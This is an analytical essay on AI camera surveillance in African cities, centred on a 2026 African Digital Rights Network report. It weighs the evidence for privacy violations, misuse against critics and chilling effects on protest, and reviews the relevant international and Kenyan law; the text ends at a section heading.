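# Privacy violations and chilling effects on African civil society from AI surveillance

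## How the camera networks work and what counts as harm

Smart city surveillance, which vendors also sell as "safe city" systems, uses software to analyse images from networks of public cameras and send them to a police or security control centre. In March 2026 researchers from the African Digital Rights Network claimed in *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* that such networks violate people's right to privacy and deter them from protest, journalism and activism in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited the report, and the Institute of Development Studies in Britain published it.

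Both editors restated their case in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Wakabi argued that recording, analysing and keeping images of people's faces in public without their consent interferes with their privacy. Roberts argued that unregulated surveillance "creates a chilling effect that inhibits the right to peaceful protest". These claims need different evidence. Whether a camera network violates privacy depends on what it records, how long the police keep the recordings and what the law allows. The chilling effect depends on what people believe about the cameras and what they then decide not to do, so a broken camera can deter people as well as a working one.

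### From the street to the archive

A typical purchase of a camera network in Africa includes between 2,000 and 5,000 cameras, according to ADF, a magazine from the US military's Africa Command. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) lists the other components as licence plate readers, facial recognition, biometric identity records and a command centre where the feeds converge.

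When a woman walks past one of these cameras, detection software finds her face in the frame, then crops and straightens the image. A neural network converts the cropped image into a string of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs of different people. The system compares her template with those on a watchlist, the set of faces that trigger an alert, and computes a similarity score for each pair. If any score reaches a threshold, the system alerts the command centre. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes these steps. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of this software.

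The owner of the system chooses the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of the people on the list. The scores mean little outside the product that generates them, because one developer may score from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000. NIST also warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) against reading them as probabilities. London's Metropolitan Police, for instance, use a minimum score of 0.64, which does not mean a 64% chance that the passer-by is the wanted person.

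The software compares faces the same way regardless of why they are on the list, whether they belong to a newspaper editor or a murder suspect. The potential for harm therefore depends heavily on who may add a face, on what grounds, and whether anyone outside the police ever checks these decisions.

When an alert arrives, an operator can compare the captured face with the listed photograph and decide whether to send officers. The London force stated in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. This review helps only to the extent that officers are willing to reject the system's matches.

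Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police in the London borough of Croydon deleted the images of people who did not match anyone on the watchlist. If a system instead keeps the footage, the face templates or both, an operator can later search for someone who was not on any watchlist when they walked past. The operator can take a photograph of a speaker at a rally and look for the same face in weeks of stored video, or take an unknown face from the crowd and search for it in a database of named people.

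Searches of this second kind usually have no threshold. As Grother explains, the software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, and a person picks from it. It returns candidates even if the right person is not in the database, so a careless investigator can always pick someone. Misidentification has already sent innocent people to jail elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

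### Number plates and linked registers

Number plate recognition is simpler. A camera at a junction or checkpoint photographs each passing vehicle, software reads the plate, and the system logs it with the time and place and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. Because plates are designed to be legible, the system can compare two strings of letters and digits without judging resemblance, although a dirty or cloned plate will still cause errors. Roberts (2023) reports in *Safety and regulating risks* that one project phase in Ghana included 50 plate recognition devices at checkpoints, alongside a plan for 8,400 cameras.

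A plate identifies a car but not its driver. Plate readings are useful to an investigator because they are logged. A few weeks of readings show where a car is usually parked overnight, and the plates recorded near a building on a given evening form a rough attendance list for any event inside.

Police can identify the people a camera films by linking the footage to other records. According to ADF, software can check footage against identity registers, administrative files, driving licences and telephone records. A watchlist of a few thousand faces lets the police recognise only those people, whereas a national identity register with photographs could in principle identify almost any adult. A driving licence file links a face to an address and often to a vehicle. A SIM register, in which mobile operators record who owns each number, links a name to a phone. Heidi Swart, a South African researcher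 and journalist, told ADF that a population register combined with stored footage can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time".

This describes what the equipment can do, but often nobody outside the government knows whether a given city has connected its cameras to its identity register. In *AI* (2026), an interview published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, Wakabi said that the public, and even parliaments, rarely learn how the systems operate, how they store data or who has access to it.

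### How many alerts are wrong

A small error rate can still produce mostly wrong alerts. The following figures are illustrative and describe no real city.

Cameras capture 5 million faces in a day, and the system wrongly raises an alert for 0.1% of them. That gives 5,000 false alerts. Among the passers-by are 50 people whom the police want, and the system catches 90% of them, which gives 45 true alerts. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

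45 ÷ (45 + 5,000) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 in every 100 alerts flag the wrong person. This is more because wanted people are rare (one capture in 100,000) than because the software is very inaccurate. The 0.1% false positive rate is realistic for a laboratory test, since NIST has tested algorithms at thresholds that allow one false positive per 1,000 searches, but it is not a measurement of any African system.

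Measured performance can be far better. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.6 million faces and 2,880 alerts, of which officers confirmed 17 as false, or one false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces. At London's rate, the imaginary city would get about 18 false alerts a day alongside its 45 true ones, so about seven in ten alerts would be right.

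In London, officers confirmed only 0.6% of alerts as false, partly because listed people are much more common there than in the example. Police there use a watchlist of some 17,000 to 18,500 faces, mostly at crime hotspots, and about one face in 1,600 sets off a correct alert. Even an accurate system is of little use where few listed people pass. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. London's false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the South East Londoner.

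London's figures probably don't carry over well to Lagos or Kampala. The London police use a modern algorithm, a strict threshold and officers standing near the camera. Grother says recognition works within a "capture envelope" of good lighting, resolution and pose, and he shows that very low resolution and a turned head can raise the rates of both false matches and misses. A camera high on a pole above a crowded road will often work outside that envelope. Accuracy also depends on the age of the software. ADF quotes Roberts as saying that his group had not observed any effort to measure the systems' effectiveness in any of the 11 countries.

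The length of the watchlist also matters. Many algorithms search a list by making one comparison after another, and for those, NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* gives a simple model. If two different people match falsely with probability *m*, a search of *N* faces raises at least one false alert with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*.

To keep false alerts at 0.1% with 18,000 faces on the list, the chance of a false match in each comparison, *m*, must be about one in 18 million. Doubling the list at the same threshold nearly doubles the false alerts. This model does not fit every algorithm, but where it does, a police force that keeps adding names without changing the threshold will send its officers after more innocent people.

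#### Differences between groups

Error rates also depend on whose faces the software compares. Grother gives results for one algorithm at one fixed threshold, for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The algorithm mistook one man born in Poland for another about once in 24,000 comparisons. For men born in Ghana, it made this error once in 1,550 comparisons, about 15 times as often.

False alarm rates vary widely between products on NIST's leaderboard, which tests searches of a whole database. One algorithm's rate for West African women was about 19 times its rate for East European women, while another's rate for any group of women was at most three times its East European rate. The database held photographs of about 350,000 people, and West African women were the smallest of its eight groups, so the 19-fold gap was not due to the software having more of them to confuse with one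 another. NIST cautions that the exact rates do not transfer to other databases.

False matches and misses have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most false matches to anatomical similarity, which causes errors even in excellent photographs, perhaps because the algorithm's training images included too few people from the group in question. Misses depend more on picture quality, and a camera that under-exposes dark skin will cause more of them. NIST's tests have generally found higher false match rates for African and East Asian faces, though a NIST presentation records that some Chinese algorithms did worse on Europeans.

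Roberts wrote in 2023 that such mistakes fall disproportionately on people with black or brown skin. Tests support this for many algorithms but not all. In Europe and America, the complaint is that a minority suffers more errors than the majority, but in an African city nearly everyone in the street would face the higher error rate if the supplier had set the threshold using European faces. The operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but the system would then miss more of the people on the list.

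London's record on this point is hard to interpret. The BBC reported that eight of ten false alerts in one period involved Black people, and the police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

More accurate software removes only some of the dangers. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and ran ten algorithms on earlier and later pictures of him. The algorithms ranked him first with high scores even in some pictures with strong shadow or with his head in full profile. This accuracy protects people whom the police might otherwise stop by mistake, but it threatens activists whom the police are looking for.

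### Cameras and phones

Reports on African surveillance often describe cameras and phone surveillance together, and evidence about one easily passes for evidence about the other. The tools work quite differently:

- Phone interception captures calls, messages or internet traffic on their way through a network, often with the mobile operator's help.
- Location data are records of where a phone has been, for example the masts to which it connected. Operators generate them in the ordinary course of business.
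- Spyware is a program that someone plants on the phone itself. It can read messages that encryption protects in transit, and some versions can switch on the microphone.
- Phone extraction means copying the contents of a device that the police have in their hands.

A street camera records bodies and vehicles in public places, but it cannot show the police what a journalist wrote to a source. Specialists treat camera surveillance separately from the interception of communications. Roberts and his colleagues sorted the technologies they studied in 2023 into internet interception, phone interception, social media surveillance, biometric identity systems and safe city systems. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) has separate chapters on facial recognition, phone extraction and spyware.

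News coverage separates camera surveillance from phone hacking less strictly. An article by Frank Kisakye in the Ugandan newspaper *The Observer*, which appears from its headline to be about camera projects, includes the allegation that Huawei helped the state get into an opposition leader's WhatsApp and Skype accounts in 2018. The allegation is serious if true, but it concerns phone hacking. Linked registers blur the boundary a little, since a face can lead to a name and a name to a phone number. The distinction still matters because a law that restricted facial recognition would not limit interception.

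### Deterrence, and the grading of evidence

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, meetings or protest because they fear being watched and what might happen to them as a result. The act must be lawful, so a burglar who avoids a street with cameras does not count. The person must also hold back. An activist who feels anxious but marches anyway has suffered something, but not a chilling effect. Finally, fear of surveillance must be among the reasons, which excludes someone who stays home only because police fired on the last demonstration.

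Civil society here means organisations and people acting publicly outside government and business, including activists, protesters and independent journalists. In the CIVICUS interview, Wakabi said surveillance makes them less willing to attend protests, because the authorities could identify them and arrest them later, and leads them to censor themselves. The summary by Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, extends the claim to "ordinary citizens", a much larger group that may not feel the same fear. Swart told ADF that people in South Africa, which is not among the 11 countries, seem to be going along with the cameras or even welcoming them.

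The privacy claim does not require such evidence about behaviour, because lawyers judge an interference by whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. But much of the support for both claims comes from reports that governments have used the cameras against particular people. Those reports vary considerably in strength and can be sorted into four grades. Three of the examples below come from London and the United States because their records are unusually open.

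| Grade | What supports the reported use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged by the authority | The police or government admit it | The Metropolitan Police publish the place, date and alerts of each London deployment |
| Documented by records or forensics | Footage, contracts, court files or technical examination | Footage of a carjacking suspect who was not pregnant contradicted the match that put Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, in detention, according to the Federation of American Scientists |
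| Reported by witnesses | People describe what happened to them or what they saw | A man named Thompson said London officers held him for 30 minutes after a false match, the South East Londoner reported |
| Feared or inferred | People suspect a use, or deduce it from circumstances | Government critics in Zimbabwe fear that facial recognition targets them, according to Inter Press Service |

Each grade applies to a single statement, and one report can contain several. Inter Press Service reports that researchers in Mozambique found smart cameras in places where political opposition is concentrated. A visitor could check where the cameras are. The claim that the government put them there to watch the opposition is an inference, and it would be strong only if other explanations, such as heavy traffic or crime in the same districts, were ruled out.

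Attribution, which means linking a particular arrest, threat or abduction to a particular surveillance tool with evidence, is harder still. If police come to an activist's door two days after a march, they may have found her through a camera, an informer, a photograph on social media, her phone's location, or an officer who knew her face. ADF mentions that cameras spread through Brazzaville and Pointe-Noire, in the Republic of the Congo, while the authorities arrested several opposition figures, journalists and human rights activists. The two developments may well be connected, but their timing does not show that a camera identified any of those people.

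Jane Duncan, a professor at the University of Glasgow, wrote in her foreword to Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025) that it is "extremely difficult to document the violence that surveillance enables", because it is less visible than the violence of conventional weapons. She was writing mainly about spyware, which can leave traces on a victim's phone for an independent laboratory to examine. Harm from cameras is probably even harder to document, because the person filmed is left with no evidence. The match, the score and the operator's decision are all on government servers, and Wakabi's complaint about secret procurement and missing oversight applies to those records.

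Official statements alone do not settle whether cameras led to an arrest either. Police may have reason to overstate the cameras' role if they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, or to credit an informer instead if they fear a lawsuit.

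## What the March 2026 report studied and found

The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) contains a detailed report on each of the 11 countries, written by researchers who draw on their experience of their own country. Yosr Jouini wrote the Algeria report. The authors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries that the institute convenes. Wakabi runs the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital policy organisation in Uganda. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the study was funded by the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded.

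Some of these people campaign on the subject they were studying. This matters more where a finding depends on the authors' judgement, but it is no reason to doubt the reported value of a contract, which others can check.

The researchers examined the technology each government had bought to watch public spaces, mainly facial recognition and number plate recognition. They also examined who supplied and financed it, which laws applied, and how the cameras had affected crime and government critics. Their sources included contracts, public accounts and court records. The country findings also extend to phones. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, lists an allegation that a company's technicians helped Ugandan security agencies intercept opposition communications.

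All 11 governments had already bought camera networks, so comparing the 11 countries cannot show how activists would behave if there were no cameras.

In earlier work, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*, Roberts (2023) documented the main companies selling to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, without trying to list every contract. The study covered five categories of technology, and camera networks were only one of them. The Omidyar Network, another philanthropic funder, supported Roberts and Oladapo in that work. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), the five governments together spent at least $1 billion a year on all five categories.

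The Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) reports at least $2.7 billion in known surveillance contracts between 2013 and 2022, or $12 per citizen. The 2026 figure for Nigeria is $470 million. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Nigeria has cut its spending, because the 2023 figure includes phone and internet interception, while the 2026 figure covers only facial recognition and number plate recognition.

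### What the governments spent

The institute put the 11 governments' spending to date at no less than $2 billion, in a press release that Inter Press Service carried on 17 March. Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. These three account for

(470 + 456 + 219) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 57%

of the total. The researchers had no figures for two countries, so the other six share about $855 million, or some $143 million each on average.

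ADF's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans’ Freedoms* (2026) gives a higher average of $240 million per country. This average probably covers only the nine countries with spending figures, since applying it to all 11 would give a total of $2.64 billion. The nine would then have spent $2.16 billion, and the three biggest buyers would account for 53% of that total.

Mauritius, with fewer than 1.3 million people, spent far more per person than the other top spenders. It spent over $350 per person, while Nigeria spent about $2. The institute called Nigeria Africa's largest consumer of Chinese mass surveillance technology, and Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) repeated the same headline figures. But the study covered only 11 of 55 countries, so it can show only that Nigeria spent the most among those 11.

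The money pays for much more than cameras. ADF reports 10,000 smart cameras in Nigeria, 6,000 in Egypt and about 5,000 each in Algeria and Uganda. Nigeria's spending works out at $47,000 per camera, which makes sense only if it also covers command centres, software, training and support.

The institute gave four reasons why the real total is higher than $2 billion:

- Governments often keep surveillance spending secret.
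- Two of the 11 countries had no figures.
- The public accounts of the other nine were incomplete.
- The study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries.

The last of these is a reason to expect a larger figure for the whole continent, but it does not mean the total for the 11 countries is too low.

The total might also be too high, because it may count contracts rather than payments. In May, Roberts told the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, in remarks that ADF quotes, that the researchers had identified "nearly $2 billion in surveillance-related contracts". The release describes the same sum as money spent, but governments sometimes cancel contracts or pay only part of them. The secrecy and the missing accounts probably matter more, but "at least" is a little firmer than the evidence allows.

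Roberts added that the market across Africa could reach $10 billion. He may have multiplied the $2 billion total for these 11 countries by five, since Africa has 55. That would be right only if the other 44 governments spent as much on average as these 11. ADF reports a smaller purchase outside the sample, a $56 million agreement that Guinea's transitional council signed on 13 March.

### Loans tied to Chinese equipment

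Much of the money came from Chinese banks as soft loans, which have easier terms than ordinary commercial loans. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) quotes Wakabi and Roberts as writing that "these huge loans are conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". The government borrows from a Chinese bank, spends the loan on a complete system from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, Hikvision or ZTE, and must repay the bank whether or not the system works.

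Wakabi said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that such a package usually includes cameras, software platforms, data analytics, training and continuing technical support. He argued that the loan makes the package affordable at first, but that the government then depends on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese technology exports at Georgetown University, gave *Jeune Afrique* a similar description.

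Zambia shows how such a loan can work in practice. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* describes a contract with ZTE. Critics asked the home affairs ministry why it had chosen ZTE over bidders they said were cheaper. The ministry terminated the contract in September 2013 over the accusations of corruption, and the minister, Edgar Lungu, referred the matter to the Anti-Corruption Commission and the Auditor General. Critics had learned enough to stop the contract, but new financing revived the project in 2016. Wakabi says that the loan model undermines transparency, and the Zambian case partly supports him.

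In 2017 the Zambian government contracted a further $78.6 million loan for the same project from the British branch of Citibank, an American bank. The two loans total $257 million, more than the $219 million in spending that put Kenya third among the 11 countries. The ranking below Nigeria and Mauritius is therefore uncertain. Zambia may not have drawn the loans in full, or the researchers may have counted differently.

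Rest of World and ADF describe the lenders as private Chinese banks, but Wakabi told CIVICUS that they were state-linked. Wakabi is right in the Zambian case, because the Chinese state owns the China Development Bank.

Chinese companies supplied every country in the sample, according to Nyabiage's *South China Morning Post* article, *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*. The institute also mentions suppliers from South Korea, Israel and the United States, and CMS adds others from Russia, the United Arab Emirates and France.

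### The findings and their scope

The editors state some findings for all 11 countries, while others concern particular places or come without any list of countries.

| Subject | Finding | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Recording, analysing and keeping images of faces without consent interferes with privacy, and the scale of surveillance often far exceeds the threat | Wakabi speaks of all 11; Biometric Update says "in many cases" |
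| Specific laws | No dedicated law governs public cameras, facial recognition or AI | Almost all |
| Prior assessment | The government did not assess human rights risks before installing the system | All 11 |
| Remedies | Citizens lack adequate ways to obtain redress for errors or abuse | All 11 |
| Crime and terrorism | The researchers found no compelling evidence of a reduction | All 11 |
| Use against critics | Authorities turn the systems on opposition figures, journalists and protesters | The summaries name Uganda, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Mozambique |
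| Chilling effect | Surveillance inhibits protest and criticism of those in power | A general claim, without a breakdown by country |

The finding about prior assessments is the easiest to test, since a single assessment from any of the 11 governments would disprove it. The researchers could have missed a secret assessment, but it would have given the public no chance to object to the cameras. The finding about remedies depends on what counts as "adequate". A country whose courts hear privacy cases can still lack adequate remedies if people cannot find out that a camera misidentified them.

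Roberts said that none of the governments seems to have tried to find out whether the cameras reduce crime, so the lack of compelling evidence does not show that the cameras failed. CMS adds that, according to court records, prosecutors have secured few convictions with surveillance footage.

The institute also argued that governments bought the systems in countries that did not need them. Its release describes Zambia and Senegal as having "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges". In the CIVICUS interview, Wakabi said only that the two countries had relatively low terrorism threats. His wording is easier to defend, because almost every country has some serious crime.

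#### Use against critics

The claim that governments use the cameras against their critics became stronger within a month of publication. In its March release, the institute wrote that the systems leave opposition politicians and independent journalists at high risk of being tracked and targeted by the state. For Zimbabwe, it reported only that critics feared facial recognition. On 7 April, CIVICUS published Wakabi's statement that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe were using AI surveillance, including facial recognition, to suppress dissent, and were identifying protesters even after the protests had ended.

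For Zimbabwe, this presents a fear as a fact. Neither the release nor the interview names a Zimbabwean identified by a camera, or cites a witness, court file or official confirming such a case. The Zimbabwean claim therefore remains in the lowest grade of evidence. CMS's summary goes further on Kenya, saying that surveillance was used to monitor activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests and that several were later abducted. As with the arrests in the Republic of the Congo, the timing alone does not show that the cameras played a part.

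The claims about how often this happens are also vague. According to Biometric Update, governments "often" use the infrastructure to monitor opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. Nyabiage wrote that they frequently repurpose it, and Wakabi said they do so consistently across the countries studied. None of them gives a number of countries or incidents. A few well-documented cases would be enough to show that the danger is real, but not that most of the cameras are there to monitor critics.

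### What supports the claim about chilling

Roberts and Wakabi both say the chilling effect is already happening. Wakabi describes missed protests and self-censorship. He adds that civil society organisations report "heightened anxiety" about the risks to their members and partners, though anxiety alone does not amount to a chilling effect.

Jouini pointed out that street protests drove political change in Algeria in 2019 and 2021, and warned that more surveillance could deter future protests. CMS's summary of her views adds that the mere possibility of being identified deters people, even where nobody can confirm that a camera led to an arrest. That is plausible, but it does not establish how many people have stayed away from protests.

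In the release and Wakabi's interview, the editors support the claim with their own judgement and what organisations told them. They cite no survey of activists, no counts of protesters before and after the cameras were installed, and no comparison between districts with and without cameras.

The authors' judgement still deserves some weight because they live and work in the countries concerned or know them well, and an organisation such as CIPESA is likely to hear from people who have changed their plans out of fear. But it is less likely to hear from people who never thought about the cameras. Activists who seek advice on digital security are probably more worried than other protesters, so their accounts can show that some people hold back but not how common this is.

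Wakabi also said that the chilling effect is worst where governments already restrict civic life. This makes sense, because being recognised is more dangerous where the police arrest people for protesting. But the effect of the cameras is hard to isolate in these countries, because people have other reasons to stay at home, including informers, beatings and the memory of earlier arrests.

Kenya shows that deterrence has limits. It was the third-largest spender in the sample, yet people protested in the streets there in 2024 and again in 2025. The cameras may well have kept some Kenyans away, but not enough to prevent the protests.

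Some of the evidence that commentators cite alongside the report comes from other sources. Global Voices credits CIPESA with documenting "a measurable retreat of expression, assembly, and independent media" across fourteen countries, but this report covered only 11, so that finding cannot come from it. ADF quotes Penplusbytes, a Ghanaian accountability organisation, about a chilling effect on investigative reporting. Penplusbytes wrote that in January, two months before the report came out, and was discussing the monitoring of journalists' online activities as well as the tracking of their movements.

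### How some findings grew in retelling

The clearest exaggeration is about the cameras' locations. The institute's release linked them to political opposition only in Mozambique. Wakabi was more careful in April, saying that cameras had "reportedly" been installed in opposition areas there and that this suggested targeting.

Khalid Bencherif, writing for Global Voices, applied the point to the whole study. He wrote that the institute's "mapping" shows cameras clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise, where people have protested and where the press has made trouble for the government, "not where ordinary crime is highest". To support this, the researchers would have needed camera locations in several cities and local figures on crime and political activity. The release mentions no such comparison, even for Mozambique. He may have misunderstood the word "mapping" in the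 report's subtitle, since it can mean a survey of who bought what as well as a street map.

ADF made a smaller mistake when it described Nigeria's $470 million as purchases in 2025, though the institute had given it as spending to date. Anyone who relied on ADF would greatly overestimate how fast Nigeria is buying. ADF also attributed to the researchers an example from the Republic of the Congo, which is not among the 11 countries. These look like ordinary errors of summary, although the magazine belongs to the US military, which has its own interest in warning African governments about Chinese technology.

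ADF also changed the finding on crime, reporting that the researchers found no evidence of a reduction when they had found "no compelling evidence" of one. The original wording allows for weak or contradictory evidence, such as a police force's own claims of success. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York advocacy group, turned the findings on misuse into a general rule, writing in its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 8* that governments buy the hardware in the name of public safety and "then point it at their own citizens".

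Wakabi said without qualification that the surveillance was not legal, necessary or proportionate, but Shinn, a scholar of relations between China and Africa, wrote that it is "often not". Shinn's wording is probably safer, because the 11 countries have different laws and different cameras.

### What the editors recommend

Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be in the public interest, but he objects to filming everyone. The editors do not ask governments to take down all the cameras.

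The editors want each country to pass a specific law on the surveillance of public spaces. According to Biometric Update, the law should define what the police may use the cameras for, limit how long technology providers can keep data, and require a judge's permission for certain kinds of monitoring. The editors also call for independent oversight bodies, open procurement and an easy way for people to seek redress after an error or abuse. They want governments to negotiate contracts that keep control of the data in the country and restrict its transfer abroad.

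In the CIVICUS interview, Wakabi also called for restrictions on facial recognition and an independent human rights assessment before a government introduces any new system. He asked civil society groups to keep documenting abuses and to give people at risk legal and digital security support. He said that donors and countries that export the technology should control its sale and financing more strictly and help pay for independent monitoring.

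Jili doubts that legislation will necessarily help. According to CMS, he warns that governments often legitimise surveillance through laws that criminalise ordinary citizens. A new camera law could likewise give the police a legal basis for what they now do without one. Requiring a judge's permission protects an activist only if the judge is free to refuse it. Jili's objection applies more to the demand for legislation itself than to open procurement or independent monitoring, which would give outsiders information they now lack.

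Open records would also help settle the disputes over evidence. If police had to log every watchlist entry and search, and an independent body could inspect the logs, an activist who suspected that a camera had led to her arrest could ask that body to check.

The institute's release, both ADF articles, CMS's summary and Biometric Update's account include no response to the report from any of the 11 governments or from Huawei, Hikvision or ZTE. ADF quotes Marina Rudyak, who teaches Chinese foreign policy at Heidelberg University, as saying that Beijing presents the technology as an instrument of "stability, security and development", but she is describing China's general position, not a response to the findings.

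## Whether the systems violate the right to privacy

Whether the cameras violate the right to privacy is a legal question that depends on which rules bind the 11 governments and whether the cameras comply with them. The rule they all share is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy. An interference is unlawful if no law permits it. An interference that the law permits can still be arbitrary, and UN bodies have interpreted the ban on arbitrary interference to require that any interference be necessary and proportionate.

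*Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa* (Ilori, 2025), a study for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, sets out what a government must show to justify surveillance. The law allowing it must be public, and precise enough for people to foresee when the authorities may watch them. The surveillance must meet a clear and compelling need that no less restrictive measure would meet. Its public benefit must also outweigh the intrusion, which usually rules out watching everyone. Ilori adds that UN bodies expect safeguards, including reasonable suspicion, a judge's authorisation, independent oversight and notice to the person watched.

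African regional law offers weaker protection. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no article on privacy, although a separate African charter protects the privacy of children. The African Commission, which monitors the main charter, has partly filled this gap with declarations and resolutions, which guide governments but do not bind them as a treaty does. Under Principle 41 of its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, states must not conduct indiscriminate and untargeted surveillance of communications. In resolution 573, adopted in 2023, the commission called for surveillance to require judicial authorisation, independent oversight and reasonable suspicion of a serious crime.

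Both texts concern communications. Filming a crowd does not intercept communications, so a government could argue that neither text applies. Indiscriminate interception is objectionable because it catches everyone in order to find a few people, and the same objection applies equally to cameras, but this is an argument by analogy. The commission's 2017 guidelines on association and assembly are more directly relevant because they allow surveillance of an association only with a court warrant and reasonable suspicion. This seems to cover a camera pointed at the door of an activists' office. In 2024 the commission asked its special rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop standards for collecting data, which suggests that it did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

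A Kenyan who believes the cameras violate her rights cannot take her case to the African Court, because Kenya has not made the declaration that would let individuals do so. She would have to rely on Kenya's constitution. Article 31 protects privacy, and Article 24 permits limits only if a law provides for them and they are reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. Ilori points out that the constitution also makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law, so a Kenyan judge can apply Article 17 of the covenant directly.

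### Privacy in a public street

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said in 2020 that protesters can suffer a violation of privacy even though they gather in public. It gave facial recognition as an example in General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly. A government may argue that people give up their privacy by going out where anyone can see their faces, but the committee rejected this argument for protests. The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind courts.

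The committee's position makes sense where the police can search stored footage, because a stranger who passes a woman outside a union office will probably forget her, but the police can later find footage of her there.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society, and that live use of the technology needs the strongest justification. Nikolay Glukhin had ridden the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and caught him in the metro a few days later, and a Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court's judgment does not bind any African state, though African courts may find its reasoning persuasive.

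Glukhin could not prove that facial recognition had led the police to him. The court accepted that it had, because Russia did not deny it and gave no other explanation for how the police found him so quickly. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology, so the judges did not expect him to produce a record. An African activist would face the same difficulty, and a judge could resolve it in the same way. But the court ruled only on how the police treated Glukhin, not on whether Moscow's cameras violated the privacy of everyone else who used the metro. Wakabi and Roberts's argument about the African networks is closer to that broader question.

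### Kenya and the requirement of a law

Kenya is a useful test case because its laws are easy to find, its courts hear privacy cases and its government wants many more cameras. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (Jili, 2022) describes a network from 2014 with 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance devices across Nairobi. The network's command centre supports 195 police stations and more than 9,000 officers.

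In June 2026 Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced cameras with facial recognition for Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu, Nakuru, Eldoret and Nyeri. The government capped the cost at KSh25 billion, according to *Kenya to Link National ID Database with CCTV Cameras* (Olage, 2026). Police would compare faces in the footage with photographs in national identity records.

In Nairobi Leo's *Murkomen reveals govt plan to install facial recognition cameras in select towns* (2026), the minister said that the systems cannot yet identify people on camera because Kenya has no database for doing so. Ilori and Jili both describe the older cameras as having facial recognition. All three could be right if the police have been checking faces against short watchlists, not the whole population. The new plan would remove that limit, which is the best argument that the cameras concern only suspects.

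No Kenyan statute deals specifically with the cameras. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 6 of 6)* reported in 2022 that Kenya had no national policy on installing and using CCTV. Ilori's 2025 study reviews seven surveillance and data laws on interception, covert tracking, cybercrime, access to devices and personal data, none of which sets rules for street cameras.

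The government could rely on the National Police Service Act, which gives the police the general task of preventing and detecting crime. That is enough to let an officer watch a street, but probably not enough for facial recognition, because nobody could learn from it who may go on a watchlist, when an officer may search old footage or when the police must delete it. Kenya's data regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, accepts in its *Guidance Note on Emerging Technologies* (July 2026) that smart city infrastructure can be a public task, but requires the public body to identify the specific statutory task it is carrying out.

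Kenyan law classes biometric data as sensitive, and the grounds for processing sensitive data in section 45 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* do not mention policing. The police might invoke the ground for data that a person has "manifestly made public", since people show their faces in the street. But showing a face in public does not publish a biometric template of it or a list of the places where the person has been.

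#### The security exemption

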